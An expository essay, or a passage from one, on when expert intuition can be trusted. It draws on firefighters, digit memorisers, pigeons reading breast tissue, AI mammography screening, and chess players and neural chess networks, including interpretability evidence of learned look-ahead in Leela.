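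If that's right, intuition can be no better than what experience has stored in memory. Kahneman and Klein therefore set two conditions for trusting it. The first is a valid environment, where cues a person could observe have stable connections to what happens next or to the results of possible actions. The second is enough opportunity to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

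A valid environment can still involve a lot of luck. A poker player who wins 55 out of every 100 even bets is playing well, despite losing the other 45. Good play reliably improves the odds, so a player can learn to recognise a favourable bet even though the cards are unpredictable.

### Firefighters, nurses, investors and forecasters

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Smoke, heat and the feel of a roof all depend on what the fire is doing, and water that hits the right place has a visible effect within a minute. But a commander's experience doesn't cover a fire like the one at the pumping station. Feedback is also incomplete, because a commander sees the result of what he did but rarely learns how the alternative would have gone.

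Nurses in neonatal intensive care also have valid cues to learn from. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. When asked in detail about particular babies, they described a range of signs, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. Nurses soon get feedback on their judgments from blood tests and the course of the illness. Kahneman and Klein don't say how often such nurses raise false alarms, which one would need to know before relying on the nurses' hunches.

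Picking stocks fails the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, investors would buy it and the price would go up straight away. For this reason, Kahneman and Klein treat the future price of an individual stock as effectively unpredictable. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products and still have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions.

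Long-range political forecasting seems to fail as well. Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions for about 15 years and found their long-term forecasts no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex. They ask how the twentieth century might have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

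Tetlock's result doesn't quite establish that useful cues were absent. Someone who predicts events ten years ahead has to wait ten years to find out whether the first prediction was right, so experts might fail even if such cues existed. It would also be circular to conclude that an environment lacks valid cues only because experts do badly in it. One way to avoid this is to check whether a statistical formula can predict the outcome. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared formulas with professional judgement. The formulas did better in 63, the professionals in eight, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Many of those 63 cases must have contained useful cues, but the cues were probably too weak for people to pick up or use consistently.

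### Confidence

An intuition that comes from a poor shortcut comes to mind as easily as one that comes from skill, and people often feel just as sure of it. Shane Frederick asked students how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents. Adding up the prices shows that the answer is 5 cents, yet about half the students at top American universities got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

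A person's confidence in an intuition depends largely on how well the information behind it fits together, and poor information can fit together perfectly. An interviewer may notice that a candidate is tall, has a firm handshake and speaks loudly. These impressions seem to confirm one another, so the interviewer feels more certain, even if none of them predicts how the candidate will lead soldiers. Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it, rather than by how sure the person feels.

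Experts can be better at noticing that a situation is strange than at diagnosing it. One fire officer in Klein's research led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The room was very hot and oddly quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, while Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the fire's response to water didn't fit the usual pattern. He could act on that without a confident diagnosis. However, a collapsed floor is memorable, and officers asked for their most challenging incidents may be less likely to mention the times they pulled a crew out and nothing happened.

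### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, so people learn the right lessons from experience. Feedback in a wicked environment is misleading, and experience can make a person more confident in a mistake.

His most striking example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for spotting which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected many of them and made his own predictions come true. A count of his correct predictions would have made him look like an expert. Wicked environments therefore differ from unpredictable ones like the stock market, and a good record of predictions isn't enough to rule out a wicked environment.

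Even firefighting can be a wicked environment, one in which feedback misleads. At a house fire, one of Klein's commanders sent his crew in through the front to drive the flames out. Attacking from the back might have been quicker, but it would have pushed the fire further into the house. He complained that officers who should have known better attacked from the back too often, to reduce the risk to their crews. Those officers presumably had plenty of experience too. But a house fire eventually goes out whichever side the crew attacks from, and an officer who has never tried the front can easily take that as proof that he chose well.

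## Digit memorisers, trained pigeons and general intelligence

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition concern the environment and the amount of practice, not the learner's other abilities. The fire commanders and grandmasters in the studies so far all used general human intelligence to learn their skills, and may or may not still need it to use them. Practice might also improve general ability, so that a chess player gets better at thinking about other things. These possibilities are easier to tell apart when a skill is very narrow, such as repeating a list of random digits.

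### From seven digits to eighty-two

Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. In 1978, William Chase, who had developed chunking theory with Simon, and K. Anders Ericsson began paying a student at Carnegie Mellon University to practise this. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) calls him S.F. and describes his memory and intelligence as average for a college student. (Ericsson identifies him as Steve Faloon in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*.) An experimenter read out digits at one per second, and S.F. repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he didn't. Afterwards he explained what he had been thinking.

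He practised for about an hour at a time, two to five days a week. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, report that he could repeat 38 digits after about six months and 70 after eighteen. His record was 82 by the end of the experiment, after two years and 264 sessions, according to Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*. Other researchers had reported spans no higher than around 20.

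On the fourth day, S.F. told the experimenters he had reached his limit. The next day his span jumped, and he said for the first time that he had been turning some of the digits into running times. These were meaningful to him because he was a serious long-distance runner who had run a marathon in under 2 hours 40 minutes. At first he coded three digits at a time. By day 26 he was including tenths of a second, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile.

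Some groups of digits don't make sensible times. For example, 896 can't be 8 minutes 96 seconds, so S.F. later coded it as the age of a very old man, 89.6. After about 100 sessions he was coding 95% of the digits he heard, most as times and about a quarter as ages. When Chase and Ericsson asked him after three months to divide running times into categories, he came up with 210, including 81 for the mile.

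Chase and Ericsson tested whether his memory depended on this code. On day 42, before he had started using ages, they gave him lists without running times or obvious patterns, and his average fell from about 16 digits to 12.7. A few days later they gave him lists made up only of running times, and his average rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

S.F.'s code was a set of narrow rules, but he could change them when they failed, and the first result would probably have been worse if he hadn't done so during the session. He read 564 as 5 minutes 64 seconds, converted that to 6:04, and remembered that he had converted it. About halfway through, he began dividing lists of 13 digits into groups of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3, instead of the 3, 3, 3 and 4 the experimenters had expected. This let him find running times they thought they had excluded.

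### Keeping the groups in order

The code made groups of digits memorable, but S.F. also had to recall the groups in the right order. Chase and Ericsson estimate that people can reliably keep the order of only three or four items in short-term memory. S.F. first got stuck at 18 digits, when he was coding three groups of four and repeating the last six digits to himself.

He got past this by deciding in advance how to divide each list, then storing each group at a particular place in the plan. Chase and Ericsson call such a plan a retrieval structure. The best-known example is the method of loci, in which people imagine the things they want to remember in different rooms of a house, and later walk through them in their minds. S.F. used positions in a hierarchy instead of rooms. From day 32, he put two groups of four digits in one cluster and two groups of three in the next. When the clusters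 got too big, he added another level, and eventually he could keep 22 groups in order in a list of 80 digits.

His speech and response times both fit this description. He paused between groups, and his voice fell at the end of a cluster. When the experimenters gave him a group and asked for the one before or after it, he took 4.4 seconds if both groups were in the same cluster and 10.1 seconds if they weren't.

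Very little of a list was in his short-term memory by the time he recalled it. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he lost almost nothing except the last few digits. By the end of the experiment, he could recall over 90% of the digits he had heard in an hour-long session. Chase and Ericsson thought chess masters also store positions in a retrieval structure, an idea that anticipated Ericsson and Kintsch's theory of long-term working memory.

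The code and the retrieval structure were nearly complete after 100 hours, but S.F.'s span kept growing. Chase and Ericsson think he was getting faster at the same steps. When he called up digits on a screen at his own pace, his pauses between groups became much shorter over the two years, especially for long lists.

One woman in the experiment invented an equally good code based on dates and times of day, in which 9365342 stood for 3:42 p.m. on 3 September 1965. She improved about as fast as S.F. until she reached 18 digits, and then stopped improving. She formed groups as they occurred to her and never developed a retrieval structure. By contrast, a second runner, D.D., learned S.F.'s system from the experimenters and reached 68 digits after 286 sessions.

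### Letters instead of digits

The practice didn't improve either man's memory for letters. After three months, S.F. could repeat only about six consonants, which is roughly normal. Both men also kept their coded groups to three or four digits throughout. So S.F. had learned to store digits in long-term memory very quickly, but he hadn't enlarged his short-term memory.

Chase and Ericsson concluded that nobody needs special abilities to develop a memory like this, only practice with a suitable code and retrieval structure. Ericsson and Charness (1994) later made a similar argument about experts in general in *Expert Performance*. They attribute expertise mainly to acquired skills and physical adaptations, which elite performers build up over more than a decade of intensive practice.

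The digit experiments show that an exceptional memory for digits doesn't require exceptional general ability, but they had too few volunteers to show how much it does require, or whether someone cleverer would have learned faster. An average college student like S.F. may well be above average for the whole population, and S.F. was unusually persistent. Another participant gave up after a couple of weeks without finding a code for the digits.

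S.F. also devised the code himself, and in that sense he used general intelligence to build a very narrow skill. He noticed that digits could be running times, found out where the code failed, and reorganised his groups when he got stuck.

Using S.F.'s code seems to take much less general intelligence than inventing it. Chase and Ericsson wrote a program with a few simple rules that predicted how S.F. would code a list about 90% of the time. The program needed no experience of running, and the experimenters supplied its rules, which they had worked out from S.F.'s explanations. It covered only the coding, not how he retrieved the groups afterwards. D.D. falls between using a code and inventing one, since he was given the system but adapted it to the races he knew best.

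The test with letters is also limited, because it shows only that S.F.'s digit code didn't immediately help him with letters. That is unsurprising, since consonants can't be read as running times. He might still have been quicker than a beginner to invent a code for letters. That would be a more general kind of transfer, and detecting it would require a second long training experiment.

### Pigeons and breast tissue

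A pigeon can't read a textbook or follow a verbal explanation, so any skill it can master requires neither ability. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues taught pigeons to distinguish benign from malignant breast tissue, a task that human beginners usually need considerable training to do well.

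Each bird worked in a box with a touchscreen that showed an image of stained tissue. After pecking the image several times, the bird had to peck a blue or a yellow button, one for malignant and the other for benign. The bird got a food pellet if it was right, and if it was wrong, the same image came back until it chose correctly. The birds saw the same 24 images, half of them malignant, in daily sessions of 144 trials. Their accuracy rose from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 85% after 15 days.

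The birds might have memorised the right button for each image, since there were so few and pigeons can remember more than 1,800 pictures. To test this, Levenson and colleagues mixed in 24 images the birds had never seen, and rewarded either answer on those so that the birds couldn't learn from the test. The birds did almost as well on the new images as on the familiar ones.

Levenson and colleagues then trained other pigeons on mammograms, the X-ray images that doctors use to screen for breast cancer. Four birds learned to spot tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer. Another four had to judge whether a visible mass was benign or malignant. On the first day of testing with new images, the birds in the three experiments gave the following proportions of correct answers:

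| Type of image | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue under a microscope | 87% | 85% |
| Mammograms with or without calcium deposits | 83% | 69% |
| Mammograms with benign or malignant masses | 71% | 50% |

After 80 days of training on the masses, only two of the four birds reached about 80% accuracy. Those two did no better than chance on new masses, because they had memorised the training images. If Levenson and colleagues had tested them only on familiar images, these two birds would have looked nearly as skilled as the birds that learned to classify tissue.

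Radiologists also find these masses difficult, so the differences may have been too subtle for pigeons. But each bird trained on only ten benign and ten malignant masses, which may be too few to learn what malignant ones have in common. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the pigeons were recognising

Malignant tissue tended to be darker and have more contrast in the images, so the birds might have been relying on little else. To check, Levenson and colleagues trained four more pigeons on single-colour versions with the brightness and contrast evened out. These birds learned the training images well and scored above chance on new images, though they were less accurate on those than the birds that had seen full colour. Colour and brightness therefore helped, but the birds could also use the shape or texture of the tissue.

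Their mistakes suggest the same thing. The benign image they found hardest contained densely packed cells, which can look like a sheet of cancer cells at low magnification. One of the malignant images they often got wrong had relatively few cells, and structures like those in some of the benign samples.

Levenson and colleagues also combined the judgements of the four birds that had trained on single-colour images, scoring each image by the number of birds that called it malignant. They assessed these scores by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The area was between 0.73 and 0.85 for the individual birds and 0.99 for the four combined.

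That figure is less impressive than it looks because the birds had already trained on all 48 images, so it doesn't show how well four pigeons would do on tissue from a new patient. Levenson and colleagues also describe it at one point as 99% accuracy, which is a different measure. The figure does show that the birds tended to make different mistakes, so combining their answers cancelled out many of the errors.

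Ten radiologists, half of them still in training, had judged the same cases for calcium deposits in an earlier study, which allows a rough comparison with the pigeons. The radiologists correctly classified 97% of the images without deposits and 70% of those with them, or about 84% overall. The pigeons averaged 72% correct on new images over the last four days of testing. But the pigeons saw only small sections of each mammogram, while the radiologists had to search the whole image.

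Part of a pathologist's skill, then, is a kind of recognition that a pigeon can learn without knowing what cancer is. The experimenters handled the rest of the task by choosing fairly clear-cut samples, reducing the decision to two options and supplying the right answer after each training trial. A working pathologist may have to deal with a badly prepared slide or a disease that is neither of the two things she was looking for.

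Pigeons, too, are more general than narrow machines. Other researchers have taught them to recognise human faces and to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's. The tissue experiment shows that this kind of recognition doesn't require language or medical knowledge, but the birds may have needed their broader ability to learn visual categories.

### Software that reads mammograms

Software designed for mammograms has a narrower range of abilities than a pigeon, and doctors have tested it on far more cases. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, researchers assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two screening methods. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, according to Lund University. The software also marked suspicious areas for the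 radiologists.

In earlier results from the trial, radiologists had 44% less screen-reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily better for patients, though, because some cancers would never have caused harm.

A more informative measure is the number of interval cancers, which screening missed and which doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give the final results:

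| | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they succeeded. They couldn't show that the software reduced interval cancers, because the difference could easily have been due to chance, so ICT&health's headline overstates the result. The software group had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, but Gommers and colleagues present those counts only as a description. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

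This is good evidence that a specialised system can take over some expert recognition in a hospital. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial compared radiologists using the software with radiologists working without it, so it doesn't show how well the software would do on its own.

Reading screening mammograms is also only part of a radiologist's job. According to AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers told reporters that the software could let radiologists focus on other clinical tasks. Those might include talking to a frightened patient or deciding with colleagues what to do about an ambiguous scan. Neither the pigeons nor the software did anything like that, so their results don't show whether it requires general cognition.

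### Chess players and intelligence tests

Strong chess players seem to do moderately better than other people on intelligence tests, which suggests that chess skill does not depend heavily on general ability. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It found correlations with chess skill of 0.19 for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), 0.19 for verbal ability, 0.25 for short-term memory and 0.35 for mathematical ability. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share, which here is between about 4% and 12%.

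Another meta-analysis found that chess players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than non-players on intelligence-related tests. That would be about seven points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. The average player would score higher than about 69% of non-players, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

Correlations can understate how much ability matters if everyone in the sample is already good at chess. Statisticians call this restricted range. Suppose the correlation between ability and rating among all chess players is *R*, and a researcher studies a group whose ratings are only *u* times as spread out as those of players in general. Under the usual simplifying assumptions, the correlation within that group will be

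r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

If *R* is 0.35 and the group's ratings are half as spread out, *r* is about 0.18. The correlation would fall by nearly half even though general ability was just as important for becoming a strong player. A weak correlation among masters is therefore poor evidence that they could have become masters without much general ability, because people with less of it may have given up long before.

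Age makes comparisons harder still. A school beginners' club includes many children who will soon stop playing, while adult tournaments mostly attract people who carried on. Adults also differ far more in how long they have practised. If ability mainly affects how fast people learn, it could matter a lot among the children and hardly show among the adults, even though it helped the adults when they were learning.

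### Tests that resemble chess

Campitelli and colleagues suspected that most earlier studies had found only modest differences because intelligence tests have little in common with chess, so they chose tasks more closely related to the game. They tested 25 strong Argentine players, who had an average rating of 2405 Elo and included seven grandmasters. The comparison group was 25 psychology students with a similar average age and the same proportion of men.

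One task was the Tower of London, which requires some planning ahead to work out how to move balls between three pegs to match a target arrangement. Another was the cognitive reflection test, a set of three problems, including Frederick's bat-and-ball problem, where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants also chose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later.

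| Average result | Chess players | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of London problems solved | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| Cognitive reflection problems solved | 69.4% | 25.2% |
| Choices of the larger, later sum | 49.3% | 23.8% |

The groups differed by more than one standard deviation on both the Tower of London and the cognitive reflection test, at least twice the gap on intelligence-related tests. There was only very weak evidence that they differed in a separate set of choices between safe and risky options.

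Someone who relied on recognition alone, always accepting the first idea that came to mind, would do badly on the cognitive reflection test. Strong chess players evidently don't accept every first idea, at least when a little arithmetic is enough to expose the mistake. They seem to be in the habit of checking their first ideas, or at least able to, however good those ideas are at the chessboard.

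The study was small, and the students may not have been the best comparison group. All three cognitive reflection problems are mathematical, and chess players tend to be better at mathematics than non-players. In one earlier study, chess players did better than non-players on the Tower of London, especially on difficult problems, but another study that limited thinking time found no difference. Some of the chess players' advantage may therefore come from taking longer over a problem rather than planning more efficiently.

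### Learning chess to get better at something else

A comparison between players and non-players can't show whether chess improved the players' abilities, as Campitelli and colleagues acknowledge. People who like planning ahead may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing it. To find out, researchers have to teach chess to people who don't play and see what else improves.

Campitelli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of such training that found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations across mathematics, reading and academic performance. A benefit of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to a little above 63% of it. They also note that a later paper criticised the meta-analysis.

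If one class gets a chess teacher while another carries on as normal, the first class might improve for reasons unrelated to chess. It also gets a new activity and extra attention, and its teachers may expect more of it. A fairer test would give the second class an equally enjoyable new activity.

Campitelli and colleagues' theory to explain the modest benefit is that a skill transfers only if the old and new tasks share some mental steps. Chess shares a few with mathematics and fewer with reading. S.F.'s digit and letter tasks shared almost none, since he couldn't turn a string of consonants into a mile time. If the theory is right, chess lessons should help most with tasks like the Tower of London. To find out whether chess gave the masters their advantage on that task, researchers could test beginners before and after a year of lessons and compare them with a class learning something else.

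## Chess networks that play without search

Digit memorisers, pigeons and chess masters all bring other abilities to the skill they practise, which makes it hard to tell what the skill itself requires. A neural network trained only on chess avoids this problem because it has no other abilities. Researchers can also measure how well the program plays with its search switched off, whereas a time limit cannot completely stop a person from looking ahead.

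### Learning from Stockfish's scores

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. They gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to estimate the player's chance of winning with each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to do this.

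Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted this to a percentage with a standard formula:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

Here *c* is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn. A player who is one pawn ahead (*c* = 100) has a 59% chance on this scale, and one who is nine pawns ahead, about the value of a queen, has a 96% chance.

Ruoss and colleagues then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these percentages. The largest version has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network takes a position and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 bands between 0% and 100%. The program runs the network on every legal move, averages the bands weighted by their probabilities, and plays the move with the highest average, without ever generating the opponent's replies. For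 example, if the output for a knight move is split evenly between 60% and 70%, the move averages 65% and ranks above a capture that averages 62%.

In a side experiment, the researchers trained three small networks on 40 million examples each. Two learned to predict scores, one for moves and the other for positions, while the third learned only to copy Stockfish's best move. The two trained on scores were about 250 Elo points stronger than the third. Few human experts get this kind of feedback on the options they didn't choose.

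The network also trained on far more chess than any grandmaster has seen. A player who took in a new position every ten seconds, roughly the pace of a blitz game, would see about 4 million in the roughly 11,000 hours it takes to reach professional level. The training set has more than 130 times as many, and a person studying three hours a day at that pace would need more than 1,300 years to see each position once. The network went through the set between two and three times.

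A grandmaster must therefore learn much more from each position. General intelligence may be part of the reason, since a player can understand a coach's one-sentence explanation of why a pawn is weak, while the network has to learn this from millions of scores. The experiment can show that playing strong chess doesn't require general intelligence, but it can't show that people could learn to play that well without it.

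### Two ratings for one network

On Lichess, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, in 174 games against people. In 228 games almost entirely against other programs, its rating was 2299.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap. Most people on Lichess rarely play against bots, so the two groups are largely separate and their ratings may not be on the same scale. People also tend to resign when they are losing badly, whereas bots play on, and the network has trouble finishing games. Its training counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three scores no higher than a mate in five. Because the network has no record of its earlier moves, it can switch from one winning plan to another and fail to win. It also makes occasional tactical mistakes, according to a chess master who looked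 at its play, and bots may punish these more severely than people do. The researchers didn't measure how much each of these matters.

Stockfish's rating suggests that the scales do differ. The version that supplied the training scores was rated 2713 against bots. If the network's 2895 were on the same scale, the network would be stronger than the program it learned from. But when Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between the programs, Stockfish finished 412 Elo points ahead. By the Elo formula, the network's expected score against it is about 8.5%.

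Blitz also favours the network, because more time to calculate would improve its human opponents' play but wouldn't change the network's moves. The 2895 rating is impressive, but it doesn't establish grandmaster strength in slow games.

The program isn't quite free of search, either. When its five best moves all score above 99%, it plays whichever of them Stockfish ranks highest. This affects only games that are practically won, so it helps the program finish them but not reach such positions.

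### Why memorised positions aren't enough

Openings repeat, so a network could memorise some of its early moves. Ruoss and colleagues took 1,000 games from a different month and found that 14.7% of the positions in those games were also in the training set, mostly from very early in the game. After that, nearly every game reaches positions that were not in the training set.

Puzzles are a stricter test. The test set had 10,000 of them, and only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data. The network got every move in the sequence right in 95.4% of the puzzles. Even if it memorised the answers to all 133 familiar puzzles, it solved at least 95.3% of the others.

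That rules out memory for whole boards, but not for parts of them. Chunking theory never required masters to have seen the whole position before, and a network with a vast number of local patterns and a good way of weighing them might also play well on new boards. Ruoss and colleagues conclude instead that their network approximates Stockfish's search-based evaluation, and that transformers are more than "mere" recognisers of statistical patterns, but good play on new positions is consistent with either explanation.

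In one experiment, they built several small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers, the stages of computation that a network runs one after another. The network with two layers solved 55% of the puzzles, and the one with 16 solved 81%, though four layers did worse than two and 32 did no better than 16. The benefit of extra layers could be a sign of look-ahead, which would require several steps in sequence, but recognising a complicated pattern may take several steps too.

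### What search adds

Ruoss and colleagues also entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in their tournament. Each program played in three versions. The first played the policy network's top choice. The second used the value network to rate the position after each legal move, then played the move with the best rating. The third used both networks in a search of 400 simulations, each of which is one pass through the program's tree of possible moves.

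| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search raised Leela's rating by 566 points over its policy network. The Elo formula converts this to an expected score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−566/400)) = 1 / 1.038 ≈ 0.96

In 100 games between the two versions, the one with search should score about 96 points. On Lichess, where the versions mostly played other bots, the difference was smaller, at 396 rating points. That is equivalent to an expected score of 91%, but the estimate rests on only 37 games for one version and 44 for the other.

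Four hundred simulations is a very small search for a chess engine. De Groot's grandmasters mentioned an average of 35 positions while thinking aloud, so Leela's search is closer in scale to theirs than to the millions of positions a traditional program examines. Even a small search greatly improves play when a good network guides it.

The value networks in the middle column try out every move and judge the result, which is a search one ply deep. Neither examines the opponent's replies, and Ruoss and colleagues count them as playing without search, so the boundary between playing with and without search is blurred. The one-ply search gained Leela 126 points and AlphaZero 215.

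Search also contributed to the strength of the networks that played without it. Ruoss's network learned from the results of Stockfish's searches, and Leela's policy network learned from Leela's own searches, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains. In training games, the program searches before each move, and the policy network then learns to match the proportion of simulations that the search devoted to each option. A rating of 2292 therefore shows how well a network can play after learning from the results of a huge amount of calculation, but it isn't evidence that anyone could reach that level by recognition if nobody had ever calculated.

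Masters may benefit from earlier calculation in the same way. A player who once spent an hour working out that a bishop sacrifice wins can recognise the opportunity in a second the next time. If so, some of what looks like recognition in an expert is the remembered result of past search, by that player or by others who wrote down what they found.

### Newer networks

Networks have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed around the geometry of chess. Ruoss's network in effect treats the board as a single line of squares, so opposite corners count as far apart even though a bishop can move from one to the other. Chessformer learns how strongly each square should affect every other square, and adjusts this to the position.

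The researchers trained a version with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself, using search to choose its moves. In a tournament where the older 270-million-parameter network's rating was fixed at 2299, the new policy network reached 2374 with less than a fiftieth of the computation. When it used its value output to evaluate each legal move, it reached 2466. That is nearly 400 points below Leela's older network with 400 simulations, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different tournaments.

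The better network also improved the full engine. Monroe and colleagues compared two versions of Leela, one with Chessformer and one with an older network of about the same size. In 2,000 games at the fastest setting, the Chessformer version won 846, lost 223 and drew the rest, for a score of 65.6%, or an advantage of 112 Elo points. At two slower settings the advantage was 111 and 105 points, so the better network helped almost as much when both versions had more time to search. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks have also beaten Stockfish in several online tournaments.

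General language models were much weaker at chess than these specialised networks when Ruoss and colleagues compared them. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023 that read the game as a written list of moves. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and had a rating of 1755 against bots, 544 points below the specialised network. They left out GPT-4 because it had struggled to finish games without illegal moves in an earlier test. Language models have changed so much since then that these results are mostly of historical interest.

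The same generation of language models was surprisingly good at predicting human moves. In figures that Monroe and colleagues quote from an earlier study, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted 53.7% of the moves people made in online games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2, a network designed for this task. GPT-3.5 had an advantage, however, because it was given the earlier moves of each game, while Maia-2 was given only the current position. Maia-3, a later specialised network that uses the Chessformer design and also takes in recent positions, reached 57.1% with less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3.5's parameters.

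### Looking for look-ahead inside Leela

A searchless network's strength doesn't show how it chooses a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of calculation inside Leela's policy network. They apparently studied the same network that Ruoss and colleagues rated at 2292. Both teams call it T82, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as a convolutional network, an older design, and Jenner and colleagues describe it as a transformer.

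The network has 15 layers. At each layer, it holds a separate list of numbers, called activations, for every square of the board. Researchers can therefore study which squares matter to a decision, and at which layer.

Jenner and colleagues needed positions that were hard to solve at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a smaller version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent h4 before the knight has moved.

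They tested this by activation patching. They altered the position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the best move no longer worked. To avoid picking up simple patterns that both networks could detect, they chose changes that strongly affected Leela's output but barely affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. If Leela became much less likely to choose the right move, that square must have held information the decision depended on.

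They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability that the network gives the right move. Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average at layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. As expected, two other squares also mattered, the one where the first move would land and the one the researchers had altered. Patching the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

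Next, the researchers cut connections inside the network. A transformer's attention heads carry information from one square to another, and one head in Leela often carried it from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. This should prevent the network from computing what the rook would do there. In 60% of the puzzles they tested this way, blocking the heads for the relevant piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5.

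Finally, they trained a probe, a simple formula for extracting information from the network's activations. Given the square of the first move, the probe identified the square of the third with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary play, because the researchers selected difficult puzzles that Leela solved. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The tests also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't show whether the network compares alternatives.

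### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting moves by both sides (seven moves are four by the player and three by the opponent). The signals were weaker for moves further ahead. A probe could still find the seventh move more often than in a random network, but its accuracy was low.

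The network's behaviour also depended heavily on the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues singled out was especially important when the line ended in checkmate, while another head mattered more in lines that didn't. The first head responded to certain arrangements of squares, such as a capture on the square where a piece had just landed, whether at the start of a line or later.

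To test whether the network compares alternatives, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about a half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the probability of each first move depended partly on the later moves in its line. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with a single solution.

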